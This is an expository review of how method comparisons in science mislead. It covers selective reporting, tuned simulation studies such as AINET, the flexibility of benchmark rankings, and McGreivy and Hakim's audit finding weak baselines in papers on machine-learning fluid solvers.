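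Psychologists and psychiatrists use standardised instruments to estimate whether a patient or prisoner will become violent. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* combined 83 studies covering 30,165 people and found that the instruments predicted violence better when one of their designers was an author of the study. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES*, an article about one such instrument, predictive validity was about twice as high in designers' studies as in independent ones. Another innocent explanation is that designers may apply their instruments more carefully than other people do. Unlike the methylation study, the review of 83 studies did not follow the same pairs, so the designers may have studied different kinds of people. The review also found no clear evidence of the effect when the researchers grouped people at moderate risk with those at low risk.

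Software engineers have had a similar dispute about models that predict which parts of a program contain errors. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher Bias*, combined the results of many experiments and concluded that the results depended more on which research group did the work than on the type of model. Critics replied in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"* that each group tended to use its own datasets and kinds of input data, which made the group's own influence hard to isolate. After adjusting for this, they found that the group mattered less than the kind of input. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes, in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, objected that the critics had reanalysed only 21% of the data. Whoever is right about the size of the effect, the critics' point resembles the case of the cancer data, where differences in how teams prepared the same patients' records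 decided which method came first.

One way to separate these influences is to let inventors run their own method but not design its test. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) propose this for statistical methods tested on simulated data. Inventors would run a new method on a shared collection of simulated datasets and compare it with stored results for existing methods. They would still have the advantage of expertise, but they would not choose the data. If the collection did not cover the situation they built the method for, they could propose new simulated data, which reviewers would examine as critically as a new method.

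Bartoš and colleagues built a prototype benchmark for methods that correct a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) for publication bias, using simulated data from four earlier papers. They added a newer method, p-uniform\*, which improved on its predecessor in the data from two of the papers but gave erratic results in the other two. The method estimates how much less often studies without a significant result are published, and some of the simulated literatures in those two sets contained few such studies or none. A test on only the first two sets would have missed this weakness, which the developers of p-uniform\* had already described.

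## Experiments that make an ineffective method look superior

When a method does worse in other people's tests than in its inventors' own, the inventors may have tailored their test to it, or the others may have run it badly. Several research groups avoided this ambiguity by using methods or data that had no real advantage to find. They made the choices that any method paper requires, but picked whichever option gave the best result. Any apparent superiority must have come mostly from those choices.

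### Reporting only the best result

Yousefi, Hua and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias when using real data sets to analyze classification performance*, studied the bias that arises when a researcher tries a classifier on several datasets and reports only the best result. They simulated this on real and artificial data with two well-understood classifiers. Linear discriminant analysis separates two groups using a weighted sum of the variables, and 3-nearest-neighbour gives a new case the majority label of the three known cases most like it. They combined these with standard ways of selecting variables and plotted the bias against the number of datasets tried.

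In all the experiments, the bias was generally larger than a difference in performance that researchers would consider significant, even when the imaginary researcher reported the second-best dataset instead of the best. That is plausible given the earlier calculation for ten equally good options, where the best score exceeds the truth by 1.54σ on average and the second-best by 1.00σ. The effect is large because σ is large in this kind of research. If a classifier's true error rate is 30%, its measured error on 50 patients has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

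Yousefi and colleagues want the field to maintain a database of datasets and require authors to report results for all of them. Boulesteix (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics research*, admires their study but argues that researchers who know their method suits only certain data can legitimately leave out the rest, as long as the paper says so. Presenting a method as general and then testing it only where it should do well is misleading.

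Trying many classifiers on one dataset has a similar effect, which Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) measured in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*. They took gene activity data from studies of colon and prostate cancer and shuffled the labels that said which samples were cancerous, so that the genes carried no information about the labels. On each of 20 shufflings, they ran 124 variants of ten common classification methods, with different settings and ways of selecting genes, and recorded the lowest error rate. The median of these lowest rates was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data.

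The prostate data had almost equal numbers of cancerous and normal samples, so a useless classifier should be wrong about half the time. A researcher who reported only the best of the 124 variants would typically have claimed an error rate of 41% for genes that predicted nothing. The best of 124 independent guesses would typically have had an error rate of about 37%, but the variants all used the same patients and often the same genes. The colon figure is less impressive than it looks because 40 of the 62 colon samples were tumours, and a program that always answers "tumour" would be wrong only 35% of the time.

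### A sensible idea that did not work

Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010) did the same with a new method of their own in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*. Linear discriminant analysis needs an estimate of how strongly each pair of genes varies together. With thousands of genes and a few dozen patients, these estimates are very unreliable, so statisticians pull them towards a simple assumed pattern. Jelizarow and colleagues took their pattern from KEGG, a database of biological pathways, assuming that genes in the same pathway are all equally correlated and that other genes are uncorrelated. The idea was plausible, and many researchers were trying to use such knowledge at the time, but it did not improve predictions.

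They had four cancer datasets and treated each as if it were the only one. They first tried 12 settings, combining three ways of selecting genes with four numbers of genes to select, and kept the one with the lowest error. In that setting they tried ten more variants of the method, which differed mostly in how they handled genes that belong to no pathway or to several. Someone inventing a method would naturally try such variants, and two of them came from an earlier publication.

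To find out how much of the result was luck, they then applied the variant and setting chosen on each dataset to the other three. The table shows the error rates, with those of two standard competitors, calculated from the published differences, in the last two columns. Nearest shrunken centroids assigns a patient to the group with the most similar average profile, and a support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

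| Dataset (patients) | New method, 12 settings | Best variant in the best setting | Variant and setting chosen on other datasets (average) | Nearest shrunken centroids | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute leukaemia (72) | 2.8–17.0% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Chronic leukaemia (22) | 15.9–27.4% | 12.9% | 22.5% | 33.3% | 39.8% |
| Breast cancer (286) | 37.5–40.9% | 34.2% | 36.4% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
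| Prostate cancer (102) | 8.1–22.4% | 7.8% | 13.6% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

After this search, the new method beat its five competitors in 18 of 20 comparisons and lost the other two by only 0.4 and 0.1 percentage points. Three of the competitors were themselves versions of linear discriminant analysis, so an author could easily remove both losses by claiming only to improve on that family and leaving out the other two competitors. Jelizarow and colleagues object that this amounts to choosing the hypothesis after seeing the results.

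An author could also report only the chronic leukaemia data, where the new method led by 1.7 to 26.9 points. That dataset had only 22 patients, so misclassifying one more or one fewer changes the error rate by 4.5 points.

The advantage mostly disappeared when the choices came from other datasets. All 12 resulting error rates were higher than the lowest one found by searching on the same dataset. The optimised method had beaten the centroids and the support vector machine in 6 of 8 comparisons, but with the carried-over choices it won 11 of 24, 6 of them on the chronic leukaemia data. The method may have a real advantage there, but 22 patients are too few to tell.

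The search could also have produced a false explanation for the new method's success. On every dataset, the new method beat a version that assumes the same correlation between all genes. Jelizarow and colleagues think it more likely that the method won because it treats most pairs of genes as uncorrelated than because it uses knowledge of pathways. When there are far more genes than patients, ignoring correlations often works better than estimating them. If their explanation is right, the sophisticated method succeeded because of a feature it shares with a simpler one.

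Ullmann and colleagues (2022) later extended this kind of demonstration to cluster analysis, using both simulated and real data. Researchers have even more freedom there because there is no known right answer.

### AINET

*Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Kook and Reeve, 2023) reports a preregistered study, so readers can compare the planned result with the embellished one. The study used simulated data, which researchers can generate in any amount.

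"Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies" introduces a method called the adaptive importance elastic net, or AINET. The ordinary elastic net is a regression with a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the weights and sets some of them to zero. AINET first fits a random forest and measures each variable's importance. It then multiplies each variable's penalty by 1 minus that variable's share of the total importance, so that important variables are penalised less. The shares add up to 1, so with 100 variables the average multiplier is 0.99, and AINET is nearly the same as the elastic net.

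The protocol specified a prediction problem like those in medicine, where a model estimates each patient's probability of having a disease. Across 128 scenarios, Pawel and colleagues varied the number of patients from 100 to 5,000, the share with the disease from 1% to 10%, the correlation between variables, and the events per variable, which is the number of patients with the disease divided by the number of variables. They used a pilot run to choose the number of simulated datasets per scenario, 2,000, that would give the precision they wanted. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). The competitors were logistic regression, the elastic net, a random forest and the adaptive elastic net, an established method that also gives each variable its own penalty.

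In the planned analysis, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and was no better than logistic regression. It consistently beat only the adaptive elastic net. Pawel and colleagues then changed the study in three steps.

They first changed the data by adding scenarios in which only a few variables affected the disease and one effect was nonlinear. AINET then beat logistic regression when there were few events per variable, and it did at least as well as its competitors in other scenarios.

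The new method was still hardly better than the elastic net, so they removed the elastic net from the comparison. They suggest that an author could excuse this by presenting the remaining competitors as a balanced selection, with one less flexible method (logistic regression), one more flexible (the random forest) and one about as flexible (the adaptive elastic net).

AINET still did not perform best in some scenarios, so in the last step the researchers reported only the scenarios with few events per variable. An author could justify this by saying that journals want short papers, or by describing AINET as a method designed for data with many variables and few patients.

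Removing the elastic net from the comparison was the most misleading change. Changing the data gave AINET a real lead over logistic regression, but the elastic net gained nearly as much, which showed that the random forest part of AINET contributed almost nothing. Without the elastic net in the table, AINET appeared to beat a simple model because of its new component. Logistic regression, the simplest competitor, stayed in the table throughout, so a reader who checked only for a simple baseline would have found one.

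In the gene studies, the false lead came largely from luck in small samples, and testing on new patients removed most of it. More data would not expose the result from Pawel and colleagues, who averaged over many simulated datasets. Anyone who reran their altered simulation with new random numbers would get the same result, because AINET does beat logistic regression under those conditions. To show that the result is misleading, an independent team would have to change the conditions or put the elastic net back into the comparison.

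Simulations also offer ways of cheating, or of fooling oneself, that real data do not. If a method sometimes fails to produce an answer, the researcher has to decide whether to drop those runs or fill in a value, and can try both. The researcher can also keep adding simulated datasets until the difference becomes significant. Someone who tests two equally good methods at the 5% level after each of five equal batches will find a significant difference at some point about 14% of the time. With very few datasets, even the random number generator's seed can determine which method wins, and Pawel and colleagues consider it particularly questionable to search for a favourable seed.

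### One benchmark, 288 rankings

These experiments were about inventors, who want their own method to win, but people who run a neutral comparison also have to choose datasets, measures and ways of summarising the scores. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues examined how much such choices matter in a benchmark that some of them published a year earlier. The benchmark compared 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients on 18 datasets that combined clinical data with several kinds of molecular data.

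They kept the methods' scores and varied only four choices:

- the datasets, either all 18 or one of eight subsets of roughly half, such as those with many patients or those with few
- the measure, either the integrated Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities over time, or the C-index, which judges only whether the model puts patients in the right order of risk
- the value to use when a method failed on part of a dataset, with four options, such as the average of its successful runs or the score of a random guess
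- the way to combine scores into one ranking, with four options: the mean, the median, the average rank, or the number of datasets on which a method came first

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, any of which a researcher could defend. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four others came second. The remaining method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, uses no information about the individual patient but still reached third place. Ten of the methods came last or tied for last in at least one combination.

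Only someone actively cheating would try all 288, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a less determined researcher, who starts from the choices in the original benchmark and goes through the four decisions one at a time, each time keeping the option that gives a favoured method its best rank. The researcher decides first how to handle failures, then how to combine scores, then which measure to use, and finally which datasets to include. Nießl and colleagues chose this order because they assumed people would be most reluctant to change the last two.

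The researcher therefore looks at 16 rankings instead of 288. The results vary only slightly less than under the full search. Eight of the 13 methods still reached their best rank from the full search, and three others came within one place of it. Eleven methods needed no more than two changes from the original choices.

The choice of measure and datasets affected the rankings most. Once those were fixed, the other two choices usually made little difference, although the largest single change in the ranking came from using the median instead of the mean. Rankings also varied more when they were based on fewer datasets. The C-index gave more stable rankings than the Brier score, possibly because it measures only one aspect of performance.

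The benchmark is still informative. The reference model, which used only clinical data, never came last and ranked first or second in about half of the combinations, compared with 15% for a method ranked at random. Some of the other methods ranked well only under very specific combinations. Someone who wanted to argue for molecular data could have picked a combination in which the clinical model ranked poorly and published the result as a neutral comparison, though it would have been easier to do the same in favor of simple models.

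Nießl and colleagues warn against generalising from one benchmark. Many of the 13 methods performed almost equally well, so small changes in their scores could move them several places in the ranking, which does not show how large the differences are. Methods with very different scores would be harder to reorder, but new methods often lead by small margins.

### How often it happens

These experiments show that ordinary choices are enough to make an ineffective method look superior, but not how often authors' choices have that effect. The researchers were trying to produce this result and knew when they had succeeded. An inventor who believes in a method may search less aggressively for favorable results, but usually has months to search and many more variants to try.

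Researchers who ran the experiments have only impressions of how common these practices are. Pawel and colleagues believe that deliberate use is far from the norm, but that unintentional use can do as much damage. Jelizarow and colleagues suspect that some optimisation of this kind happens in almost every project on methods, possibly including their own. These views are compatible, because a researcher can drop a competing method for a reason that seems good at the time and never ask whether it would have seemed as good if that method had lost.

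Competitions provide some evidence of how often researchers overestimate their methods' performance, because organisers can compare participants' estimates with the actual results. *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines* describes a competition in which participants built programs to diagnose Alzheimer's disease (AD) and estimated their accuracy on the data they had. All 29 entries did worse than estimated on patients whose diagnoses the organisers had kept secret, by almost 20 percentage points on average. In a 2014 contest on medical images, 46 of 48 entries did worse than estimated.

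Overestimates are therefore common, but these figures are an unreliable guide to published papers. Participants may take less care with their own estimates when they know an independent test will follow. The hidden patients may also have differed from those used to build the programs, which would lower accuracy even without selective reporting. Overestimating a method's accuracy also does not necessarily exaggerate its advantage, because the competing method's accuracy may be overestimated just as much.

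The same paper suggests looking for signs of selection in published results. Programs trained on data from more patients should be more accurate, so if studies with fewer patients report higher accuracy, those results have probably been selected.

### Protocols written in advance

Pawel and colleagues recommend that researchers write a protocol before a simulation study and preferably preregister it. For AINET, the protocol named the scenarios, the competitors, the main measure and the treatment of failed runs. A reader who compared it with the paper would have seen all three later changes. Without the protocol, reviewers could have noticed that the elastic net was missing, but not that the team had dropped it, or that the team had added the nonlinear effect after disappointing results.

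A protocol can allow changes, since researchers can't foresee every problem. Pawel and colleagues suggest running a small pilot, reporting it, and publishing each amendment with its date and reason. Researchers can also hide the names of the methods until they finish the analysis, or have one team generate the data and another analyse them. If the names had been hidden, searching through the 288 rankings would have been pointless, because nobody would have known which method to favour.

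Still, a protocol protects less in a simulation study than in a clinical trial. Recruiting patients for a trial takes months or years, so if the trial was registered before the first patient enrolled, the researchers did not know the results. A simulation may take an afternoon, and a researcher could run it repeatedly until the favoured method wins, then write the protocol and run it once more. Pawel and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is unclear whether protocols reduce questionable practices in simulation studies as they seem to in other fields.

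A protocol also cannot stop researchers from choosing a favourable design at the start. Suppose the inventors of AINET had guessed that it would do well with few relevant variables, a nonlinear effect and few events per variable. They could have registered only those scenarios, left out the elastic net for the reasons given above, followed the plan exactly and reported every result. The paper would have been just as misleading, even though it was completely transparent. This can happen without dishonesty, because people usually invent a method with a certain kind of data in mind and then test it on that kind.

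Pawel and colleagues protected against this by justifying their scenarios with evidence from outside the study. For example, they limited the number of variables to 100 because reviews of medical prediction models show that such models rarely use more. They also want reviewers to ask for conditions under which the new method should perform worse than its competitors or fail.

For real data, Boulesteix recommends that a method's inventors first develop it on example datasets and define as precisely as possible what it is for, then test it on other datasets of the kind it is meant for and report all the results. Jelizarow and colleagues considered whether cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into a part for fitting and a part for testing, could replace the fresh data. In principle it could, if the inventors repeated the choice between variants within every split. But they usually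 try variants one after another over several months, and by the end they may have forgotten some of them.

Testing on fresh data also corrects for the forgotten variants, because none of them was adapted to that data. It does not correct for a weak baseline or for a competitor that the inventors left out.

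## A full audit of one literature: machine learning for fluid equations

Counting the weak baselines in a literature requires working out what a strong baseline would have been for each paper. McGreivy and Hakim, two plasma physicists at Princeton, did this for papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. They also reran ten of the published comparisons with stronger baselines.

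### What a solver does

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity changes across space and time. The Navier–Stokes equations, for instance, govern the velocity and pressure of a fluid. Exact solutions exist only for a few simple flows, so engineers compute approximate ones. A standard solver divides space into a grid, starts from known values, and uses the equation to calculate how they change over a short time step, repeating this calculation until it reaches the time of interest.

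A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. In two dimensions, halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of cells, and most solvers then need time steps half as long, so the work grows about eightfold. With second-order methods, a common class, the error falls to about a quarter. The same solver runs faster on a coarser grid but with a larger error, so its speed means little unless we also know its error.

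To build a machine-learning solver, researchers usually run a standard solver many times and train a neural network on the results. The trained network then produces an approximate solution in one or a few passes. Because the network learned from the standard solver's output, it can hardly be more accurate than that solver, so the argument for using it rests mostly on speed.

The standard solvers count as simple here only because nobody fits them to data. Some are intricate, and mathematicians have refined them for decades. The audit is therefore better evidence on whether authors oversell new methods than on whether simple methods are as good as complicated ones.

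### Two rules and 82 papers

McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. First, the methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime. If a network has an error of 3%, for example, researchers should coarsen the standard solver's grid until its error is also about 3% before comparing runtimes. Otherwise, a solver on a coarse grid would count as orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine grid. Second, the baseline must be an efficient method for the equation, since two standard methods with the same error can differ enormously in speed.

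The auditors looked for every paper available by 1 April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They accepted stand-ins for speed, such as the grid resolution a method needs. They judged each paper by its main claim, usually a number in the abstract, and gave it a pass, a warning or a fail on each rule. When they were unsure, they gave a pass.

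The audit found 82 such papers. Machine learning was claimed to beat a standard solver in 76 of them and reported to do worse in four, while two had similar or mixed results. Of the 76, 60 (79%) failed at least one rule, two got a warning and 14 made a fair comparison. Adding up the individual papers' scores gives 41 that failed on equal accuracy and 25 that failed on efficiency, with six counted in both groups.

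Most of the 41 papers made the mistake of timing the network against a more accurate solver, the one that had produced the training data.

The inefficient baselines were more varied. In one paper, the researchers used a two-dimensional code as the baseline for a problem that varies in only one dimension. In three others, the abstract mentions a weaker competitor than the one in the results or the appendix. According to one of these abstracts, the new method often outperforms the finite element method, a standard technique, but in the appendix a more refined version of that technique outperforms both.

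Among the 14 papers with fair comparisons, the largest speed-up reported as a main result was four to five times. Every claim of a hundredfold speed-up or more came from a paper with a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that the more impressive the result, the more likely the comparison was unfair. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a slower baseline produces a larger speed-up.

### Ten comparisons with stronger baselines

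The most cited of the 76 papers introduced the Fourier neural operator, a network that splits a flow into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longer waves by learned weights and adds the waves back together. Its inventors reported that it was up to a thousand times faster than traditional solvers. For the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations on a grid of 256 by 256 points, they reported that the network took 0.005 seconds and a standard solver took 2.2 seconds, 440 times as long. But that solver had generated the training data, so its error was far smaller than the network's.

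McGreivy and Hakim looked for a faster standard solver for the same problem that was about as accurate as the network. They used a discontinuous Galerkin method, which describes the flow inside each cell with several curved functions instead of a single number. A grid of 7 by 7 cells with eight functions per cell was enough. That is 392 numbers for each quantity, compared with 65,536 points on the original grid. The network was still faster, but only by a factor of seven.

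Even that factor comes from comparing a network on a graphics processor (GPU) with a solver on a laptop's ordinary processor. McGreivy and Hakim think that comparisons on the same kind of hardware are usually the fairest. It's unclear how much a GPU would have helped their solver, because GPUs are fast when they do thousands of operations at once, and 49 cells allow far fewer.

The other nine reruns followed the same plan. The table, based on McGreivy and Hakim's results, lists all ten.

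| Equation | Published result for the machine-learning solver | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, 2D (the Fourier neural operator) | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Navier–Stokes, 2D, slower and more viscous flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Navier–Stokes, 2D, turbulent flow | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection, 1D | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
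| Burgers', 1D | needs 4–8 times fewer values | needs 2–4 times fewer values |
| Burgers', 1D | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers', 1D | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Burgers' and wave, 1D | much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Poisson, 2D | faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Poisson, 2D | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

(Advection is the transport of a substance by a flow, Burgers' equation is a simplified model of a fluid, and the Poisson equation gives the pressure in many flow calculations.)

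The stronger baseline beat the machine-learning solver in seven cases and reduced the solver's lead in the other three. In nine of the ten, it was roughly a hundred or more times faster than the original baseline. We would expect this if the published leads came largely from neglected baselines, since only the baseline changed.

In one of the Poisson cases, the standard software that the inventors used for comparison took almost 20 seconds on a 256 by 256 grid. It used multigrid, which solves the problem on several grids of different fineness and is generally the best choice for large problems. McGreivy and Hakim solved the equations directly with LU decomposition in 12 milliseconds. Elsewhere in the audit, they fail papers for *not* using multigrid. Which baseline is strong depends on the size of the problem, so machine-learning researchers could follow sound general advice and still choose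 one that is over a thousand times slower than a textbook method.

The turbulent flow case is one of the few in which researchers corrected their own result. The Google researchers who developed the method had used a finite-volume solver as the baseline, which is reasonable but not the fastest choice for smooth flow in a box. Some of them later built a strong spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, and concluded that machine learning had little potential to speed up simulations of two-dimensional turbulence beyond it. Their later paper is one of the four in the audit in which researchers reported doing worse than the baseline.

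For their ten papers, McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited ones on problems in one or two dimensions with simple shapes, where standard methods work best. So we can't infer that machine learning would lose 70% of fair comparisons on three-dimensional flow around a car.

### What authors left out

Weak baselines explain why published wins are too large, but not why losses are so rare. To study how results are reported, McGreivy and Hakim took all 400 papers that cited the Google paper in June 2023 and kept the 232 whose abstracts described experimental results as good or bad. Of these abstracts, 220 (94.8%) gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results. Criticism of an older method did not count as a negative result if the abstract then presented a new method as the solution.

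A high share of positive abstracts is weak evidence of bias on its own, because abstracts are short and authors use them to announce what worked. Authors who cite a celebrated success may also be enthusiastic about the method. McGreivy and Hakim's natural experiment is more informative because it compares authors who thought their method was faster with authors who thought it was slower.

McGreivy and Hakim's second group consisted of 60 papers that used physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) on fluid equations and compared their accuracy with a standard solver's. A PINN represents the solution of one particular problem, and training adjusts the network until it satisfies the equation. This usually takes hours or days, whereas a standard solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. Only five of the 60 papers (8%) mentioned speed relative to a standard solver in the abstract,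 and only seven (12%) mentioned it anywhere. Among the 76 papers that claimed to be faster or to use less computation, 61 (80%) mentioned it in the abstract.

This depends on an assumption about what PINN researchers believed. McGreivy and Hakim argue that these researchers must have known that PINNs were slower than standard solvers, since it was common knowledge, they had run the standard solver themselves to measure accuracy, and most were trying to make PINNs faster. That is convincing, but the same facts suggest that they may have had an innocent reason for not reporting it, which is that every specialist already knew. An engineer from another field who read the paper would still be misled.

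A more serious problem is that the two groups were selected differently. A paper could join the 76 only if it compared speed somewhere, so papers on other kinds of networks that never mentioned speed were left out. The 80% therefore overestimates how often authors in that field report speed. The search found 358 candidate papers, of which 276 did not qualify for various reasons. If none of those 276 mentioned speed, the share would fall to 17%, still twice the PINN figure. It could be lower if the search also missed many papers that never mentioned speed. The 12% does not have this problem, and it shows by itself that authors rarely report a comparison they expect to lose.

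Close reading turned up more direct signs of outcome reporting bias. McGreivy and Hakim list six papers that gave the runtime for some equations but not for others, and nine that measured performance in an unusual way that made the method look better or hid a loss. For example, one paper on plasma simulation reported that a network reduced the number of solver iterations by about 25%, but its first author told McGreivy and Hakim privately that the whole calculation took significantly longer with the network.

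McGreivy also left negative results of his own unpublished. In the essay *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, he describes trying PINNs in 2019 on simple equations from plasma physics. After extensive tuning he got one solution that looked right, but no amount of tuning worked on slightly harder equations. A friend at another university had also failed. McGreivy presented only a poster at an obscure conference, and by his account four years passed before anyone published a paper on how PINNs fail. That paper now has almost a thousand citations, so many other people had probably run into the same difficulty.

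### How far to trust the audit

To find papers, McGreivy and Hakim listed 258 researchers they knew of or came across, went through the titles on each one's Google Scholar profile, and then checked every paper that cited one of two well-known articles. Medical reviewers usually search databases instead. Keyword searches found no additional papers. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that they may have missed papers with few citations, but this probably matters little for their finding that 79% of the 76 papers had weak baselines, because 29 of the 38 most cited papers had them and so did 31 of the 38 least cited.

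The scoring relied on judgement. McGreivy scored the papers, and Hakim decided which methods count as efficient for each equation. They emailed each paper's authors and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven agreed and suggested improvements, two added information and six disagreed. McGreivy and Hakim changed six scores as a result. The efficiency rule required most of the judgement, because it is usually harder to decide whether a method is efficient than whether two methods had the same error. Without the efficiency rule, 41 of the 76 papers (54%) still fail.

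McGreivy and Hakim were not entirely neutral either. For some of the reruns they used a type of solver on which Hakim had already published, and they set it up specially for each problem. But McGreivy had also spent years on the machine-learning side. His doctoral thesis, *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), proposed ways to make machine-learning solvers respect physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, and he had hoped that the approach would work. The code for the reruns is public, so a sceptic can check them.

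The audit's most important limit is that McGreivy and Hakim excluded weather and climate, flow through porous rock, the turbulence models that engineers use most, solid mechanics, and inverse problems, in which researchers infer unknown causes from measurements. They acknowledge that they do not know whether the same problems affect those areas.

Weather forecasting is the clearest counterexample to general pessimism about machine learning for fluid equations. McGreivy writes that machine-learning forecasts have been up to 20% more accurate than traditional ones, though at lower resolution. A likely reason is that forecasters can train and test networks on records of past weather. Traditional forecasts are imperfect, partly because they approximate clouds and other processes smaller than their grid, so a network can be more accurate as well as faster. In the audited papers, the standard solver's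 output usually counted as the correct answer, so a network could not be more accurate than the solver.

### Counting the cost of training

Even a fair comparison of speed ignores the time researchers spend on generating data and training the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that authors report how many problems a network must solve before it has saved any time. If the data cost D, the training costs T, a standard solver of equal accuracy needs time t per problem, and the network is s times faster, that number is

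N = (D + T) / (t(1 − 1/s)).

Suppose the researchers generated 1,000 training solutions, each using as much compute as one baseline solve, and that training itself used none. A network ten times faster than the baseline breaks even after 1,111 problems, and one a thousand times faster after 1,001. A hundredfold difference in the advertised speed-up changes the break-even point by only a tenth, and any network has to solve more problems than it was trained on to break even.

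Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, measured the break-even point for the Fourier neural operator on Darcy flow, the seepage of a fluid through porous material. With 1,000 training examples, the network broke even with the standard solver after about 30,000 problems on a 64 by 64 grid and about 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid. The finer grid raised the break-even point because the network took longer on it without becoming more accurate, since its error depended on its training data. The standard solver could therefore match the network's accuracy on a coarse grid, which needed less computation.

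Huang and colleagues also calculated that the Fourier neural operator's 440-fold speed-up per problem, in the main application its inventors chose to show, shrinks to about 1.5-fold when the time spent generating data and training is included. That figure still uses the slow original baseline, so a numerical solver of equal accuracy would probably have taken less computing time overall.

The computation spent on training matters less if many people reuse one network. A car manufacturer that tests a million body shapes can justify a large training run, but a researcher who needs forty simulations can't.

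### Replies and newer tests

Other specialists had raised similar doubts before the audit. In a conference talk, Barba (2023), an engineering professor, quoted a published claim of a thousandfold speed-up and asked what the network had been compared against. According to one of the slides, a solver written in the programming language Julia and running on an ordinary processor was 7,000 times faster.

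McGreivy reports reactions to the audit in his essay. Barba called it solid evidence for concerns about hype. Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research that had independently reached similar conclusions, called it "a nice summary of why I moved on" to weather and climate.

Johannes Brandstetter had a more personal stake, because McGreivy and Hakim had found the method in one of his papers to be about a thousand times slower than a strong baseline, and he has co-founded a company that sells physics simulations based on machine learning. He argued that the methods might do better on complex industrial problems and that the field remained very promising. In a published comment, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (Brandstetter, 2024), he accepts that fair comparisons are difficult and asks for stronger benchmark problems. He could be right about industrial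 problems, since the ten reruns covered none of the harder ones.

The best evidence for his view comes from Huang and Stuart (2026), *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, which compares neural operators with standard solvers on Darcy flow, two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow and the air pressure on the surface of vehicles. The paper compares the methods at equal accuracy and uses a suitable solver for each problem, but deliberately leaves out the computation needed for data and training. In all three tests, the networks could be substantially faster at low or moderate accuracy, and the standard solvers did better at high accuracy.

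The networks were fast for different reasons. On Darcy flow, the network saved little arithmetic but used operations that modern hardware does very quickly. On Navier–Stokes, it replaced many small time steps with a few large ones. On the vehicles, it predicted the surface pressure directly, while the solver computed the airflow around the whole car. The baseline for the vehicles was OpenFOAM, a widely used general-purpose package that McGreivy and Hakim consider slow, so a specialised solver might narrow that gap.

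Some newer papers favour the standard methods. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) reports that a model based on finite differences, a classical technique, beats neural operators on simple equations. But the paper also proposes that model, so it is a method paper too.

Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce one recent machine-learning method with its original code. On every nontrivial problem, its errors were 1.8 to 40 times larger than its inventors had reported. Training it took as much computation as 5.7 million standard solves. Published figures do not always understate the error, though, since their own version of the Fourier neural operator had only 0.6 to 0.7 times the published error on Darcy flow. Across their three case studies, the evidence was usually weakest for claims about speed and performance on new kinds of problems.

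Researchers are evidently more aware of weak baselines than they were in 2023, but we don't know whether the 79% has fallen, because nobody seems to have applied the two rules to a large sample of papers written after April 2023.

### Benchmarks with hidden answers

McGreivy and Hakim recommended that journals accept registered reports and that funding agencies pay for challenge problems like CASP, a contest in which researchers predict the shapes of proteins before the answers are public. Shared benchmarks for these equations already existed, including *PDEBench* (2022), which provides data and code for comparing new models with standard solvers and other networks. But *CTF4Nuclear* (2026) notes that researchers run *PDEBench* and two similar collections themselves and report their own scores.

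Shared benchmarks can also give conflicting rankings. Huang and colleagues compared published results for the Fourier neural operator and U-Net, an older type of network. The operator beat U-Net on every task in PDEBench, 43% of the tasks in a second benchmark and 20% in a third. On a fourth benchmark, eight of 11 variants of physics-informed neural networks each won at least one of the 18 tasks.

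In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) cite weak baselines and reporting bias as reasons for having a referee score new methods instead of their inventors. Participants get training data and submit predictions for test data with hidden answers. The referee then scores the predictions and posts the results on a leaderboard (*Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, 2025). The first version used two well-known systems, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves, and the Lorenz system, a small model of chaotic motion.

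Each model gets 12 scores, for tasks such as forecasting over short and long periods, removing noise, and learning from little data. Wyder and colleagues began by tuning and evaluating 18 models. The public competition shows how many times each team has submitted, so readers can discount a high score that took many attempts.

Having 12 scores makes a model's weaknesses harder to hide, but it also gives researchers more chances to find a favorable result to promote. If 18 models were equally good and the scores were independent, any given model would come first on at least one score about half the time. Readers can check such a result against the other 11 scores, which are also public.

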